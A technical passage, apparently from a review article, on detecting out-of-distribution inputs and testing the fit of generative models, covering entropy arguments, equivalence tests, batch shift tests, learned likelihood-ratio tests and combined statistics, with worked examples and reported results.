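The idea that simple images have high densities also has a version based on entropy. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) reports a clear negative correlation between the complexity of images and their likelihood. The entropy explanation by Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem also covers imperfect models, for which the difference between the two average log-densities is

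E_P[log p_θ] − E_Q[log p_θ] = KL(Q ‖ P_θ) − KL(P ‖ P_θ) + H(Q) − H(P)

A negative difference means that OOD inputs have the higher average. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) tests this explanation by adding random noise to SVHN images, which raises H(Q), and scoring them with Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and CelebA. The AUROC rises with the noise and approaches 1 once the noise has a standard deviation of about 1 percent of the pixel range.

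Noise raises entropy, but it also makes the images less like samples from the model, which increases KL(Q ‖ P_θ). Suppose that under the model, the difference between two neighboring pixels follows a normal distribution with a small variance v. Suppose also that this difference has the same variance in images of house numbers, and that noise raises it to 10v. The average log-density then falls by 4.5 nats, 1.15 from the increase in entropy and 3.35 from the increase in divergence. The paper's theorem gives a lower bound on the difference in average log-density, and this bound rises with the noise, but it omits the divergence term because Q is unknown. The experiment therefore does not show how much of the improvement is due to entropy.

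In a further experiment, the same paper replaces each test image with pure noise before giving it to the flow. The noise has a larger standard deviation when a pretrained classifier finds the image less similar to the training images. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the AUROC was 0.994, compared with 0.026 for the ordinary density score. The paper takes this as evidence that entropy, not image content, determines the ranking. But ranking the images by similarity alone had an AUROC of 0.995, and the flow reproduces that ranking as long as it gives stronger noise a lower density, so the result is weak evidence about how flows treat real images.

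The entropy formula is also consistent with both sides of the dispute about p. In the million-point example with 10,000 OOD points, KL(Q ‖ P_θ) is 4.61 nats, KL(P ‖ P_θ) is 0.01, H(Q) is 9.21 and H(P) is 13.82, which gives the correct difference of −0.01. Because Q has low entropy, a small model error is enough to cause the reversal, but the reversal would not occur without that error, since Q's points have no probability under P.

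### Which assumptions can be tested?

| Explanation | True density at house numbers | Main assumption | Can data test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typicality | High, over a tiny volume | The supports overlap | No |
| Estimation error | Zero | The supports are disjoint | No |
| Local pixel features | Either | The model's architecture and inputs favor low-level features | Yes, by changing them and retraining |
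| Entropy | Either | House numbers have much lower entropy, and their divergence from the model is not large enough to compensate | In part, because both quantities are hard to estimate for images |

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of disjoint supports is untestable, and the opposite assumption is untestable too. If none of CIFAR-10's 60,000 images is a house number, that rules out, at the 5 percent level, a probability above about 1 in 20,000 that the underlying distribution produces one, but it does not rule out a probability of one in a billion. A generative model cannot settle the question either, because the density it assigns to house numbers is what is in dispute.

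The two explanations imply different results for a perfect model. If the supports are disjoint, its density score would detect every house number, but if the true density is high on house numbers, the score would still fail. For an imperfect model, the million-point example shows that the reversal can persist until the error is too small to notice in held-out data, so both explanations allow a model to fit better without detecting better.

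## What can one input show, and what takes a batch?

A single input can provide strong evidence that it came from outside P, but hardly any about whether the model fits, which takes many observations to test. Some monitoring systems also evaluate new inputs in batches, so they share features of both problems.

### One misfit at four sample sizes

Suppose the model is N(0, 1) but the true standard deviation is 1.02, as for one coordinate of the earlier 3,072-dimensional example. A two-sided test of a single value at the 5 percent level then rejects 5.5 percent of the time instead of 5, so a rejection is hardly any evidence of misfit.

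An extreme value is also weak evidence that the model differs from the true distribution. At 6, the true distribution's density is only about twice the model's. But the density of N(6, 1) there is 66 million times the model's, so an operator who suspects that some inputs come from N(6, 1) learns a great deal from that one value.

Assessing fit requires more values, because the standard deviation estimated from n values has a standard error of about 1/√(2n). The last column of the table shows how often a test at the 5 percent level rejects the model because the sum of the squared values is too large. This sum is the statistic T from the 3,072-dimensional example, taken over observations instead of coordinates.

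| Number of values | Standard error | Distance from 1 to 1.02, in standard errors | Model rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | 5.5% |
| 100 | 0.071 | 0.3 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 0.0071 | 2.8 | 88% |
| 100,000 | 0.0022 | 9 | practically always |

The model's error is the same in every row, and the model is good enough for many purposes. An interval that should contain 95 percent of values contains 94.5 percent. If the clinic's model of men's heights had the same error, the two thresholds for flagging a record would each be off by 0.3 cm.

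*Do Generalized-Gamma Scale Mixtures of Normals Fit Large Image Datasets?* (2025) notes that a model may still be useful in practice when a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejects it, so it also uses the test statistic to measure the size of the misfit. In the example above, the largest gap between the true curve and the model's curve is 0.0048. As the sample grows, the statistic approaches this number, while the threshold for rejection keeps falling, from about 0.13 with 100 values to 0.0043 with 100,000.

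### Testing against a tolerance

One remedy is to state in advance how much misfit is acceptable. Let Δ(P, P_θ) be some measure of the difference between the two distributions, and let δ be the tolerance. There are then three null hypotheses to choose from:

Exact fit: P = P_θ

Misfit within the tolerance: Δ(P, P_θ) ≤ δ

Misfit at or beyond the tolerance: Δ(P, P_θ) ≥ δ

Rejecting the second hypothesis is evidence that the model is too far off, while rejecting the third is evidence that it is close enough. An ordinary goodness-of-fit test cannot provide evidence that a model is close enough, because it may fail to reject a bad model for lack of data. Statisticians call a test of the third hypothesis an equivalence test. Regulators and drug companies have long used these tests to show that a cheaper drug works like an established one.

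Suppose the tolerance is a 5 percent error in the standard deviation, and the estimate comes out at exactly 1.02:

| Null hypothesis | 100 values | 10,000 values | 100,000 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact fit | Not rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| Error of at most 5 percent | Not rejected | Not rejected | Not rejected |
| Error of at least 5 percent | Not rejected | Rejected | Rejected |

With 100 values, none of the tests is conclusive. The standard error is larger than the tolerance, so no estimate could have shown that the model was close enough. With 10,000 values, the ordinary test rejects the model and the equivalence test accepts it. Both results are correct because the model is wrong, but by less than the tolerance.

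Liu and Briol (2024), in *On the Robustness of Kernel Goodness-of-Fit Tests*, built a test of the second hypothesis for models with many variables. They measure misfit with the kernel Stein discrepancy, which uses functions that average exactly zero over draws from the model. The discrepancy is the largest average over the data among all such functions within a size limit. Computing it requires only the gradient of the model's log-density. The test subtracts the tolerance from the estimated discrepancy and rejects if the remainder is larger than chance would explain.

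One experiment used 500 values from a standard normal distribution, with some replaced by an outlier. The usual test rejected the standard normal model with high probability when the outlier was large, even if it made up only 1 percent of the data. A test that tolerates 5 percent contamination almost never rejected the model when outliers made up 1 or 5 percent of the data, but its rejection rate approached 100 percent as their share grew further.

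A tolerance also reduces the test's power, because it covers every misfit of the same measured size, not only the kind the user had in mind. When Liu and Briol set the tolerance wide enough for data with very heavy tails (a Student's t-distribution with five degrees of freedom), the test no longer detected wrong tails at all.

Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, reverse the hypotheses. One version of their test uses a normal approximation, and the other resamples the data. They tried both on MNIST, with images of the digit 1 as the reference and a mixture of 1s and 3s as the data. The normal approximation too often led to false findings of equivalence when the two distributions differed by more than the tolerance. The resampling version kept this error under control and almost always detected equivalence when the data contained no 3s.

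They concede that choosing the tolerance is hard, and suggest the smallest one that gives the test a chosen power, such as 80 percent, against misfits up to a size the user sets. In the MNIST experiment they set this size to zero. The tolerance then depends only on chance variation and shrinks as the sample grows, so by their theorem, the test would fail to establish equivalence for any imperfect model if the sample were large enough. The tolerance was meant to solve this problem, but it does so only if the user sets a positive size.

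That size has to come from the model's use. *Unknown Unknowns* (Cruz-Martinez, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues, 2026), a review of machine learning in physics, points out that comparing distributions can expose an error in a model but cannot show whether that error affects the quantity being measured. A 2 percent error in the standard deviation is harmless in the one-dimensional example, but in 3,072 dimensions it raised a detector's false alarm rate from 5 to 47 percent.

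### Rare inputs and ordinary-looking batches

An unusual input is not necessarily evidence against the model. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues distinguish outliers, which are rare under the model, from misspecification, which shows up as events that occur at the wrong rate, have unexpected properties, or should not exist. A rare event that occurs as often as predicted supports the model. Their example is the merger of two black holes, which gravitational-wave detectors pick up rarely, but about as often as theory predicts.

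The heights model predicts that about 5 in 10,000 men are at least 200 cm tall. The clinic's detector flags every one of them, but finding five in a file of 10,000 supports the model. Finding 20 would be strong evidence against it. Finding none would also be strong evidence against it, even though the detector would have no such men to flag, because the model gives that result a probability of less than 1 percent.

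Even when data clearly contradict a model, the contradiction alone does not show whether the model or the data are at fault. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues recall that in 1998 two teams set out to measure how quickly the expansion of the universe was slowing down, and found that it was speeding up. The data were sound, and the model of the universe was wrong. In 2011 the OPERA experiment measured neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. In that case the theory still held, and the measurements came from an unintended source, a fault in the timing equipment.

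Every input in a batch can also look ordinary even when the batch as a whole does not. Suppose the clinic buys a new height gauge that reads 2 cm too high. The detector now flags 5.8 percent of men instead of 5 percent, a difference nobody would notice in 100 records. But the mean of 100 records has a standard error of only 0.76 cm, so a test of the mean at the 5 percent level detects the fault 75 percent of the time. With 400 records, it almost always does.

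Conversely, a batch can pass even when it contains an anomalous record. A record of 145 cm is almost four standard deviations below the men's mean, so the detector flags it. Among 99 men's records, it lowers the average by about 0.3 cm, less than half a standard error, so the batch can still pass. An operator should therefore use the detector to decide about each input and a batch test to find a faulty gauge.

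### Comparing a batch with P

Batch monitoring resembles goodness-of-fit testing in its use of many observations, but it has the null hypothesis of out-of-distribution detection:

H₀: x₁, …, x_n ~ P

The difference between P and P_θ matters more as n grows. Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026) demonstrate this in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. A probabilistic circuit is a generative model made of sums and products of simple distributions, so many of its probabilities are easy to compute exactly. The paper's detector compares a batch's average likelihoods at many points inside the circuit with the averages expected under the circuit's own distribution. It requires no held-out data, and the researchers calibrated the competing methods on samples from the circuit too.

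They measured false alarm rates on samples from the circuit and on real held-out data. On the circuit's samples, every method's rate stayed near the nominal 5 percent at almost every batch size. The next table shows the rates on real data, averaged over five tabular datasets.

| Batch size | Typicality: false alarms | Typicality: OOD batches detected | Maximum mean discrepancy: false alarms | Maximum mean discrepancy: OOD batches detected | New detector: false alarms | New detector: OOD batches detected |
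|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 12% | 2% | 3% | 4% | 4% |
| 10 | 5% | 35% | 7% | 68% | 7% | 72% |
| 100 | 9% | 61% | 17% | 98% | 9% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 75% | 85% | 81% | 100% | 18% | 100% |

Larger batches made both OOD data and the circuit's own errors easier to detect. With batches of 1,000, the typicality test flagged three quarters of the batches that came from P. The new detector did better on these datasets, but on MNIST at full resolution its false alarm rate reached 82 percent at that batch size. These alarms are correct rejections of the hypothesis that the batch came from P_θ, but they don't help someone find out whether the data source has changed.

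Calibrating on batches from P avoids this if there are enough held-out data. Suppose an operator treats the mean of 1,000 held-out records as the exact mean of P and then monitors batches of 1,000. On average, a nominal 5 percent test will raise false alarms 17 percent of the time, because the held-out mean varies by chance as much as the batch mean does. A two-sample test allows for the variation in both means.

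Even when a test is calibrated on P, a large batch can reveal a shift too small to matter. If a height gauge reads too high, a 0.2 cm error is as easy to detect with 10,000 records as a 2 cm error is with 100. An operator may therefore prefer a test that responds only to harmful shifts.

### A test for harmful shift

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a test for tabular foundation models, which are networks pretrained on millions of synthetic tables. Given a table of labeled examples and some new rows, the network predicts the new labels without further training. Its accuracy can drop unnoticed if the new rows come from a different distribution than the labeled ones.

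The null hypothesis is that a batch of unlabeled rows comes from P, the distribution of the labeled examples. The test uses 128 labeled rows from P, called the anchor, and a batch of 128 new rows. It retrains the last part of the network, usually for only 50 steps, to predict the anchor's true labels and to reverse the network's original predictions on the new batch. It does not involve a density model.

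If the new rows resemble the anchor, the two aims conflict and the network's error on the anchor stays high. If they differ from the anchor, the network can change its predictions on them without raising its error on the anchor much. An unusually low error on the anchor is therefore a sign of shift.

To find out what counts as unusually low, Nguyen and colleagues repeat the procedure on 50 batches known to come from P, restoring the original network each time. They flag a new batch if its anchor error falls below the 5 percent quantile of these 50 results. If the settings are fixed in advance and the batches are independent draws from P, the false alarm rate is at most

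0.05 + 1/(50 + 1) ≈ 0.070

In checks on six datasets with no shift, the average false alarm rate was between 0.064 and 0.068, depending on the conditions.

The main experiments used two foundation models, TabPFN and TabICL, and 14 datasets with known shifts. Nguyen and colleagues called a shift harmful if it lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points, which made seven shifts harmful and seven benign. The table shows some of the results.

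| Dataset | Change in accuracy (points) | Batches flagged, TabPFN | Batches flagged, TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | +9.4 | 0% | 0% |
| Diabetes Readmission | +2.3 | 92% | 100% |
| Credit Default | −2.8 | 100% | 24% |
| Bank Marketing | −4.4 | 98% | 100% |
| Camelyon17 (tissue images) | −8.9 | 19% | 100% |
| Waterbirds (bird photographs) | −11.6 | 46% | 99% |
| UCI Heart Disease | −15.6 | 71% | 71% |
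| Covertype (forest types) | −83.5 | 100% | 100% |

Averaged over all 14 datasets, the new test with TabICL flagged 95 percent of harmful batches and 43 percent of benign ones. A much simpler score, the network's confidence in its top prediction, flagged 95 and 55 percent. Maximum mean discrepancy flagged 94 and 83 percent. With TabPFN, the new test flagged 77 and 53 percent. This was worse than a plain comparison of the network's predicted probabilities, which flagged 88 and 53 percent. The new test's advantage over older methods therefore depends on the foundation model.

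These results also fall outside the false alarm guarantee, because Nguyen and colleagues chose the learning rate for each dataset using known OOD batches. A single fixed rate, which the guarantee does cover, lowered the AUROC by only 0.005 on average, but it had larger effects on individual datasets. On the CIFAR-10 shift, for instance, the AUROC fell by 0.10 with TabPFN and by 0.23 with TabICL.

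The guarantee does not limit alarms on benign shifts. The Diabetes batches come from a different distribution than the labeled examples, so rejecting the null hypothesis is correct even though the network became slightly more accurate. This counts as an error in the experiments because the test is evaluated by harm, which is not part of the null hypothesis. On Adult Income, the anchor error also separated shifted batches perfectly from ordinary ones, but it was higher on the shifted batches instead of lower, so the one-sided test raised no alarm.

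Nguyen and colleagues explain why a test without labels for the new rows cannot perfectly track the loss of accuracy. That loss depends only on how much probability moves into or out of the region where the network makes mistakes, but their statistic responds to changes everywhere. In a simulation, they shifted the inputs in a direction that had no effect on accuracy. The test stayed close to chance for a shift of 0.7 standard deviations but responded to shifts of 2.1 and 7.1. The test also cannot detect a change in the relation between inputs and labels if the distribution of inputs stays the same, however much accuracy falls.

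## Which test statistic suits which question?

Every test statistic detects some departures from the null hypothesis better than others. An omnibus statistic, such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, is sensitive to many kinds of departure, while a directed statistic is highly sensitive to one kind that the tester has specified in advance.

Omnibus statistics suit goodness-of-fit testing, because the tester seldom knows beforehand how a model fails. They have less power than a well-chosen directed statistic, but a large held-out set usually makes up for that. An OOD detector often has to classify a single input, so a directed statistic is better if the operator has some idea of what Q looks like.

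### The Anderson–Darling statistic

The Anderson–Darling statistic is a common omnibus choice for one-dimensional data. Like the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, it compares the cumulative curve of n observations, F_n, with the model's curve, F_θ. Instead of taking the largest gap, it adds up the squared gaps along the whole curve:

A² = n ∫ (F_n(x) − F_θ(x))² / [F_θ(x)(1 − F_θ(x))] dF_θ(x)

The denominator is proportional to the variance of the gap at x when the model is correct. This variance is small in the tails, so gaps there count for more. A gap at the model's 1st percentile counts about 25 times as much as an equal gap at the median. If the model is correct, A² averages 1 and exceeds 2.49 about 5 percent of the time.

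To see how much power a test loses by being broad, suppose the model is N(0, 1) and the tester has 10,000 held-out values. The sum of squares T, used in earlier examples, is a directed statistic that detects values too far from zero on average. The table shows how often each test rejects the model at the 5 percent level.

| True distribution | Sum of squares | Anderson–Darling |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of 1.02, mean of 0 | 88% | about 30% |
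| Standard deviation of 1, mean of 0.05 | 7% | practically always |

The sum of squares is much better at detecting a wrong standard deviation but has almost no power to detect a wrong mean. With 40,000 values, the Anderson–Darling test would detect the wrong standard deviation about 97 percent of the time, so a tester with enough data doesn't have to guess which error to look for.

### Training a classifier to find the misfit

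The Anderson–Darling statistic needs one number per observation. For data with many variables, a tester can instead train a classifier to distinguish held-out data from the model's samples. If the model fits perfectly, no classifier can do better than guessing on fresh examples. An accuracy of 55 percent on 2,000 fresh examples is 4.5 standard errors above chance, which is strong evidence of misfit.

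Such a classifier also learns where the two distributions differ. If it trains on equal numbers of both kinds of example, the best possible estimate of the probability that x is real is

c(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + p_θ(x))

and therefore

c(x) / (1 − c(x)) = p(x) / p_θ(x)

The right side is a likelihood ratio, the density of x under one distribution divided by its density under another. *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning* (Amram, Letizia and Kuusela, 2026), a review of searches for unknown particles, calls this shortcut the "likelihood-ratio trick". It lets a tester estimate the ratio without knowing either density. The result is an omnibus test whose direction comes from the data.

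### A learned likelihood-ratio test from physics

Physicists developed the New Physics Learning Machine (NPLM) to look for unexpected phenomena in collider data. *Learning to Validate Generative Models* (Cappelli, Grosso and colleagues, 2025) uses it to test how well generative models fit.

The test compares a reference sample R with a tested sample D. One comes from the true distribution and the other from the generative model. Let r and g be the densities behind R and D. The method writes one as a distortion of the other:

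g(x) = e^(f(x)) r(x)

The function f is zero wherever the densities agree. Cappelli and colleagues build it as a weighted sum of Gaussian bumps centered on data points, and train it as a classifier between the two samples, so that f(x) approximates log[g(x)/r(x)]. With N_D and N_R for the sample sizes, the test statistic is

t = 2 [ Σ f(x) over D − (N_D/N_R) Σ (e^(f(x)) − 1) over R ]

The first sum is the estimated log-likelihood ratio of the tested sample. The second is a correction, needed because e^(f(x)) r(x) may not integrate to exactly 1.

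Because the method computes t on the same data it used for training, t tends to be large even when the two samples come from the same distribution. Cappelli and colleagues find the null distribution of t by repeating the whole procedure, including the training, with tested samples drawn from the reference distribution. A few hundred repetitions are too few to measure a p-value of one in a million, so they fit a chi-squared distribution to the resulting values of t. It matched well in every case they checked, although they do not yet know why.

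Their first experiment used mixtures of three normal distributions in 4 to 30 dimensions. They trained RealNVP flows on samples of different sizes and reported the results as Z-scores, which express a p-value as a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A Z-score of 1.64 corresponds to a p-value of 0.05, and a Z-score of 5 to about 3 in 10 million. Each cell of the table gives the median Z-score with the true distribution as the reference, then the median with the flow as the reference.

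| Training samples | 4 dimensions | 8 dimensions | 20 dimensions | 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.9 / 7.3 | 8.9 / 6.8 | 14.5 / 10.2 | 15.0 / 9.8 |
| 200,000 | 4.8 / 3.0 | 9.9 / 6.3 | 6.5 / 4.1 | 7.3 / 4.9 |
| 500,000 | 1.9 / 1.0 | 3.0 / 1.1 | 2.1 / 0.9 | 3.1 / 1.8 |

More training data usually meant a lower Z-score and therefore a better fit. The null hypothesis, P = P_θ, is the same in both directions, but the evidence against it was stronger when the true distribution was the reference. Cappelli and colleagues suggest that flows often put some probability where real data are rare or absent, and that samples from those regions stand out against real data. Similarly, in the million-point example, 1% of the model's samples are points that P never produces, although the model can produce every held-out observation.

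The second experiment tested FlowSim, a model that generates simulated particle jets described by 16 measurements. With the standard simulation as the reference, the median Z-score was 1.0 for 10,000 generated jets, 3.8 for 50,000 and 11.8 for 200,000. The test rejects any imperfect model, including FlowSim, once the sample is large enough. Cappelli and colleagues apply this to set a practical limit on how many generated events a physicist can use before the model's errors become apparent. For FlowSim, the discrepancy stays below one standard deviation up to about 10,000 jets and below five up to about 70,000.

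The learned function f also helps fix a model by showing where it fails. Cappelli and colleagues picked out the 1 percent of generated points with the highest values of f. In a poor four-dimensional flow, these points showed that the flow modeled the tails of the distribution poorly. The points from a better flow were spread more evenly, as one would expect if most of them scored high by chance.

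Even this test detects some errors better than others. Wide Gaussian bumps, for example, smooth over narrow discrepancies. Grossi, Letizia and Torre (2025), in *Comparing Generative Models with the New Physics Learning Machine*, explain that the usual width is the 90th percentile of the distances between reference points, which gives fairly even sensitivity to a wide range of anomalies. If the distances cluster around several values, they use a smaller width based on the first cluster. They set all such options using only reference data, so that the test isn't tuned to a particular error.

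Grossi and colleagues also describe a way to compare tests of fit. They distort a known distribution by gradually increasing amounts and record the smallest distortion each test detects. Their benchmark is the likelihood ratio computed from the two exact densities, which no other test can beat. They point out that a learned test takes computing time, so a simpler test may be preferable when a model's errors are large.

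Amram and colleagues stress that no test has power against every alternative. They recommend building physical knowledge into a search, so that it is sensitive to plausible new phenomena and less sensitive to noise and instrument failures. They also suggest running several searches with different assumptions.

### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

If an operator knows both P and Q, the best detector flags the inputs with the highest likelihood ratio, q(x)/p(x). By the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933, this is the most powerful test at any given false alarm rate.

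Flagging a tiny interval of width dx around x adds p(x)dx to the false alarm rate and q(x)dx to the power. The ratio q(x)/p(x) is thus the power gained per unit of false alarm rate. To get the most power without exceeding a false alarm rate of 5 percent, the operator should flag the inputs with the highest ratio first and continue until the rate reaches that limit.

Let P be N(0, 1), as in the earlier example of a narrow distribution inside a wide one. All tests in the table have a false alarm rate of 5 percent. The density test flags values more than 1.96 from zero. If Q is N(0, 0.1²), the likelihood ratio is proportional to e^(−49.5x²), which is highest at zero, so the best test flags values within 0.063 of zero. If Q is N(3, 1), the ratio is proportional to e^(3x), and the best test flags values above 1.645.

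| Test | Values it flags | Power against N(0, 0.1²) | Power against N(3, 1) | Power against N(−3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density | Below −1.96 or above 1.96 | practically 0 | 85% | 85% |
| Likelihood ratio for N(0, 0.1²) | Between −0.063 and 0.063 | 47% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| Likelihood ratio for N(3, 1) | Above 1.645 | practically 0 | 91% | practically 0 |
| Budget split between center and tails | Between −0.031 and 0.031, below −2.24 or above 2.24 | 25% | 78% | 78% |

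Each likelihood-ratio test is the most powerful test against its own Q but can have almost no power against another. The density test is a little less powerful than the best test against N(3, 1), but it also works against N(−3, 1). The last test has some power against all three distributions but is not the best against any of them.

The operator does not need to know Q exactly. The test that flags values near zero is best against N(0, ε²) for every ε below 1, and the density test is best for every ε above 1, so it is enough to know whether OOD inputs are more or less spread out than in-distribution ones. Similarly, flagging values above 1.645 is the best test against N(μ, 1) for every positive μ.

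With batches, the operator may also need to know what share of the inputs is OOD. Amram and colleagues describe a dataset in which a share λ of the events comes from an unknown signal and the rest from known background processes:

p_data(x) = (1 − λ) p(x) + λ q(x)

For a single event, the ratio p_data(x)/p(x) equals 1 − λ + λ q(x)/p(x), so it ranks events in the same order whatever λ is. For a batch, the best statistic is the product of these ratios over all events, and its ranking of batches can change with λ. If λ is small, the best statistic is sensitive to a slight excess of suspicious events in a mostly ordinary batch.

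### Stand-ins for the unknown Q

In practice Q is usually unknown, but many detectors make an assumption about it anyway. Zhang and Wischik show that several published scores are likelihood ratios in which some stand-in distribution, q̃, replaces q:

score(x) = log q̃(x) − log p_θ(x)

Bishop's constant is the simplest stand-in. It reduces the score to the density of the input, with the results already described for house numbers.

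A second option is to train one density model on the in-distribution images and another on a large, general collection of images, then compare the two densities. A feature that all images share, such as similar colors in neighboring pixels, raises both densities, so it largely cancels in the comparison. The operator can also skip the density models and train a classifier to separate the two collections, as in tests of fit.

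If no suitable collection is available, one can create a stand-in by damaging the training data. One method perturbs the training images enough to destroy the objects in them but not the backgrounds, and trains a second model on the result. Suppose the density of an image is the product of a density for its object, x_S, and a density for its background, x_B. If both models treat backgrounds alike, the background terms cancel:

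q̃(x) / p(x) = [q̃(x_S) q̃(x_B)] / [p(x_S) p(x_B)] ≈ q̃(x_S) / p(x_S)

Yet another stand-in requires no second model. The 2019 paper on input complexity compresses each image with a standard program and counts the bits, L(x). Its score, with higher values more suspicious, is

−log₂ p_θ(x) − L(x) = log₂ [2^(−L(x)) / p_θ(x)]

This amounts to choosing q̃ proportional to 2^(−L(x)), which assigns higher probability to images with smaller compressed files. Images of house numbers compress well, so their high density under a CIFAR-10 model is no longer as strong evidence that they are in-distribution.

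Bomatter and colleagues tested this correction with PNG compression and a newer kind of flow. It raised the AUROC from 0.105 to 0.782 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. But a stand-in that favors simple images can fail when the OOD images are not the simpler ones. When they trained the flow on SVHN and used CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, the AUROC fell from 0.980 to 0.729, and for CelebA against CIFAR-10 it fell from 0.728 to 0.224.

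*Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis, 2025) describes a detector for driving scenes, trained with unfamiliar objects pasted into street photographs as artificial outliers. A small classifier learns to separate the pasted pixels from the rest, using features from a network that already labels roads, cars and so on. Its output gives the likelihood ratio for each pixel. Pasted objects only approximate what a car might meet, so the classifier also estimates how much evidence it has, which makes it less confident about pixels unlike any in its training data. Averaged over five benchmarks, the method had the lowest false positive rate of those compared, 2.5 percent, and an average precision of 90.9 percent.

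How well a stand-in works depends on how much it resembles the inputs that arrive. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures of keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class, "anything else". The classifier recognized bottles and cans as OOD, because they resemble cups. It often failed on hamsters and mice, which have more in common with porcupines.

Zhang and Wischik extend their framework to detectors that flag an image when a classifier is uncertain about its label. They write the uncertainty, H(x), as a likelihood ratio by choosing q̃ proportional to e^(H(x)) p(x). But the same step works for practically any score s(x), since the ratio of e^(s(x)) p(x) to p(x) ranks inputs in the same order as s(x). Being able to write a score as a likelihood ratio is therefore no evidence that it detects well. The formula is still useful because it gives the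 Q for which a score would be ideal, and an operator can judge whether that Q is likely.

### Testing one latent vector as a sample

Goodness-of-fit statistics can detect OOD inputs without a stand-in for Q. Bomatter and colleagues make the strongest case for this with their method, Signal in the Noise (SITN). SITN treats the coordinates of an image's latent vector as a sample and tests whether they are normal and independent, as they would be if the image came from P and the flow were perfect.

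To test for normality, it uses the Anderson–Darling statistic. Sort the D coordinates from smallest to largest as z_(1), …, z_(D), and let Φ be the cumulative curve of the standard normal. Then

S_AD = −D − Σ ((2i − 1)/D) [ln Φ(z_(i)) + ln(1 − Φ(z_(D+1−i)))]

where the sum runs over i from 1 to D. This is A² in a form that is easier to compute. It is large when the coordinates have the wrong mean, the wrong spread or the wrong shape of distribution. Because of the sorting, it ignores where each value sits in the image, so an image-like pattern passes as long as its values have the right distribution.

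The second statistic looks for such patterns. A Fourier transform splits the latent vector into waves of different frequencies, and the power spectrum (PSD) gives the strength of each. The statistic is the standard deviation of these strengths divided by their mean:

S_CV = σ_PSD / μ_PSD

For pure noise, the strengths follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, so S_CV is close to 1. A regular pattern concentrates power in a few frequencies and raises S_CV. Bomatter and colleagues acknowledge that no single test detects every form of dependence. S_CV also stays the same if every coordinate doubles, so S_AD is needed to detect errors of scale.

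To combine the two, SITN converts each statistic into its rank among held-out in-distribution images and takes the larger rank:

S_SITN = max( F̂_AD(S_AD), F̂_CV(S_CV) )

Here F̂ is the share of held-out images whose statistic is at most the given value. An image is therefore suspicious if it is unusual in either respect.

The table shows AUROC figures for single images.

| Training set | OOD images | Density | Typicality | SITN |
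|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.671 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.986 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.986 |

SITN did best on five of the six pairs and almost equaled the density score on the sixth. Its weakest result was for CIFAR-10 against CelebA, a pair that is sensitive to how researchers prepare the images. Bomatter and colleagues shrank the CelebA faces to the size of the CIFAR-10 photographs, because enlarging the photographs would blur them and make detection trivial. This choice alone changed the AUROC of an earlier diffusion-based detector from 0.999 to 0.502.

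In a further test of the CIFAR-10 flow on 19 kinds of image damage, such as blur, fog and compression artifacts, SITN averaged 0.85, compared with 0.69 for typicality and 0.59 for density. For reduced contrast, however, SITN scored 0.60, below typicality's 0.69. S_AD was more sensitive to changes in brightness, and S_CV to motion blur.

These results show that a broad test of fit can detect a wide range of OOD inputs, but it can also mistake the model's misfit for an OOD input. For example, the plain backgrounds described earlier remain visible in the latent vectors of CIFAR-10 photographs as well as those of house numbers, so S_AD detects an error in the flow and the detector flags the photograph. Bomatter and colleagues suspect that the network's architecture causes the error.

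The same error may also help SITN. If house numbers have plain backgrounds more often than photographs do, part of the AUROC of 0.946 comes from the flow's failure to handle plain backgrounds. A flow that fits more accurately could then be worse at detecting house numbers. Testing this would require a flow without the error.

### Combining two statistics

Since every statistic misses some out-distributions, it makes sense to combine statistics with different weaknesses. Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues (2022), in *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests*, pair the typicality statistic with Rao's score statistic, which dates from 1948. The score statistic is

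S = ∇ℓᵀ I⁻¹ ∇ℓ

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the new inputs' log-likelihood with respect to the model's parameters. The matrix I, called the Fisher information, describes how much this gradient normally varies. A large S means that training on the new inputs would change the model more than usual. For neural networks the full matrix is too large to invert, so Bergamin and colleagues use a simpler approximation.

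They show how the two statistics differ using a model whose only parameters are the means and which has learned a D-dimensional standard normal distribution exactly. For two inputs, the score statistic depends on ‖x₁ + x₂‖², the squared length of their sum, while the typicality statistic depends on the average of their squared lengths.

If OOD inputs are like in-distribution ones except that every coordinate is positive, their lengths have the same distribution, so typicality cannot detect them. With at least two inputs, the score statistic detects them easily, because positive coordinates add up instead of partly canceling. In 3,072 dimensions, ‖x₁ + x₂‖² averages about 10,060 instead of 6,144. With only one input, the score statistic also depends only on length, so it cannot detect the difference either. If the OOD input is instead a vector of zeros, the score statistic is zero, its least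 suspicious value, but typicality flags the input because it is far too short.

Bergamin and colleagues compute a p-value for each statistic from held-out data and combine the two with Fisher's method:

X² = −2 (ln p₁ + ln p₂)

If the input comes from P and the statistics are independent, X² follows a chi-squared distribution with 4 degrees of freedom. Two p-values of 0.06 combine into 0.024, so two weak signals can together lead to rejection at the 5 percent level. But p-values of 0.02 and 0.90 combine into 0.09, so an uninformative statistic can mask the evidence from the other one.

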